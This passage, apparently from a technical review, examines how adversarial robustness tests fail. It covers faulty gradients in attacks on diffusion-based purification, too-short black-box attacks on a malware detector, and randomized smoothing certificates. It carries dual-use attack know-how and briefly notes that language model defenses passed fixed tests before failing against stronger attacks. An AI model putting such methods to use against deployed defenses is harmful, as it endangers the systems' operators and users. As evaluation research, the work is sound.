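The probes were also never wider than 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Probes this narrow can't smooth out ripples like those in t − 0.02·sin(100t), so SPSA would have followed the same misleading slope as PGD. All the white-box attacks also used the cross-entropy loss. The study convincingly identifies one masked model, but its evidence that kernel machines in general are more robust than ordinary neural networks would be stronger if it had used the full AutoAttack.

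### Diffusion purification and faulty gradients

A test can also fail because the tester's software computes the wrong gradient. This happened repeatedly in tests of diffusion-based purification. This defense adds random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's change, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and classifies the result. The diffusion model has learned what natural images look like, so the defender hopes it will return a natural image that the classifier labels correctly.

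Backpropagating through all these steps takes too much memory, so early testers approximated the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that computing the gradient directly gave a stronger attack than the adjoint method, a common approximation. BPDA with the identity function also approximates the gradient poorly here. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works against blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change the image, but diffusion models change even clean images considerably.

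Later testers computed the full gradient by saving the image after each step and recalculating the step when the backward pass reached it. *ADBM* (2024) combined this with many attack steps and many random draws, and argued that the high cost was worth paying to avoid a false sense of security. But Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined, including these:

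- Rounding changed the times at which the diffusion model ran, so the backward pass could differentiate slightly different steps from those the forward pass had taken.
- Some attacks averaged too few random draws, which made their gradients very noisy.
- Some defenses guide the denoising by comparing each intermediate image with the input. The attacks ignored this connection to the input, partly because standard software does not compute the necessary second derivatives by default.

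Correcting the gradient lowered the measured accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, from 62.11% to 48.05%, even though the corrected attack took only ten steps. Both tests purified the final image only once to decide whether each attack had succeeded.

Judging by a single trial also understates the risk. If an adversarial image fools the classifier after 20% of purifications, one trial will miss it 80% of the time, while ten trials will catch it about 89% of the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about attackers who can resubmit an image.

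Kassis and colleagues therefore purified each image ten times. They scored the attack in two ways, counting it as a success if any of the ten labels was wrong, or only if the majority label was wrong. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Correct all ten times | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Full gradient, earlier software | 36.91% | not measured |
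| Full gradient, corrected software | 17.19% | 39.45% |

In the earlier results, BPDA's crude approximation did better than the supposedly exact gradient. This was a warning sign, although the two attacks also used different versions of PGD. The corrected gradient did much better than either.

MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell the most. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so if the software drops the guidance gradient, the attack cannot compute how the input affects the result. The original paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when one misclassification among 128 purifications counted as a failure, and 25.78% by majority vote. The majority figure is the fairer comparison, because the original test gave the attack only one chance instead of 128.

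DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy of 39.45% suggests that purification gives some protection against small changes to each pixel. Kassis and colleagues then tried smooth changes that spread across neighboring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. These lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. The standard budgets don't cover these changes, so the results don't contradict the 39.45%.

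An evaluator can also remove the randomness from the test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that did so and found 16.8% accuracy. Removing the randomness makes the attack easier than it would be against a service that draws new noise each time, so the figure describes the cleaning process more than the deployed defense.

Reported results for newer defenses are much better. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.10% accuracy under the smooth-change attack, compared with 0.0% for standard purification. But that attack predates the defense, and MimicDiffusion's original result was even higher. Language model defenses have also passed fixed tests and then failed against better attacks. Talluri cites a case where the attack success rate rose from 2% to 50%.

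### When a black-box attack fails

A failed attack does not prove that a model has no errors, although a single successful one proves that it has some. In the linear example with a starting score of 3, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ random changes at the full budget of 8/255 would flip the label. A tester could try 5 trillion of them and find none that works, even though one FGSM step succeeds.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) relies heavily on failed attacks. Its malware detector represents each program as 2,381 numbers. When the detector seems uncertain, it rounds these numbers more coarsely and gives more weight to a second model that uses simpler features of the file.

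| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 2,847 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 18.7% | 1,923 | 3,000 |
| BPDA with averaging over random draws | 31.5% | 38 | 50 |

Gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. Because the black-box attacks did no better, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the robustness is not a result of masking.

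The results rule out a defense that collapses completely within a few thousand queries, but they give little evidence about what would happen after more. On CIFAR-10, which has a similar number of input components, HopSkipJump's median change more than halved between 1,000 and 5,000 queries and was still shrinking after that. A test that stopped at 3,000 queries would have missed many images on which the attack could have fooled the model with a small change.

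Two features of this detector also slow HopSkipJump. The detector estimates its uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, which can make labels near the boundary inconsistent, and even a little label noise weakens HopSkipJump considerably. Its coarse rounding can break the boundary into steps, and small probes around one step reveal little about the overall slope. Chen and colleagues fooled a random forest behind a similar rounding step, but they allowed 25,000 queries.

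The black-box results also cover only the defended detector. Without the success rates of Square Attack and HopSkipJump on the undefended detector, we can't tell how much of their failure was due to the defense. Perhaps these attacks work badly on malware features with so few queries, even without the defense.

BPDA is the most relevant attack in the table because it was adapted to the defense, but it ran for at most 50 steps, and CRDR kept losing accuracy well beyond 50. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi themselves suggest that the defense performs as it does against Carlini and Wagner's attack because rounding disrupts the gradient. A convincing test would run BPDA for hundreds of steps with wider approximations of the rounding, and give the black-box attacks at least ten times as many queries.

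The higher cost to the attacker may still be useful, but it is modest. With 5,000 queries per attempt and a success rate of 24.3%, an attacker would need at most about 21,000 queries per success on average. At the prices Feng and colleagues give for commercial services, these queries would cost $21 to $31.

### Proving that no attack can succeed

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a model's label for a particular input. The share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks, but such calculations take too long for large networks.

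Randomized smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, works with classifiers of any size. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most common. No change with an l2 length below

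R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If p_B is unknown, the defender can use its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, so no attacker with the standard l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 can change the label, regardless of how many queries they make or what they know about the model.

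If the decision boundary is flat and a distance D from the image, noise leaves the label unchanged with probability p_A = Φ(D/σ). Solving for D gives the formula for the radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so a classifier with any other boundary and the same p_A is at least as safe after smoothing.

Gradient masking can't inflate this radius because the calculation uses only labels. For the saturated linear classifier, the constant k would not change the radius.

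The defender has to estimate p_A from a limited number of noisy copies. The next table shows the largest radius the defender can certify with 99.9% confidence for σ = 0.25 when all the copies get the same label.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p_A | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

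Using a hundred times as many copies raises the radius only from 0.62 to 0.95. Adding more noise would also raise the radius for a given p_A, but noise makes images harder to classify, which tends to lower p_A.

The norm matters too. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an l2 length of 1.74, which is outside a certified l2 radius of 0.58. That radius guarantees safety only against l-infinity changes of up to about 2.7/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet match adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. Kassis and colleagues similarly object that certificates for diffusion purification require thousands of noisy copies per image and do not cover larger changes that people still fail to notice.

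A certificate can also be wrong because of a bug in the software that produces it. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.
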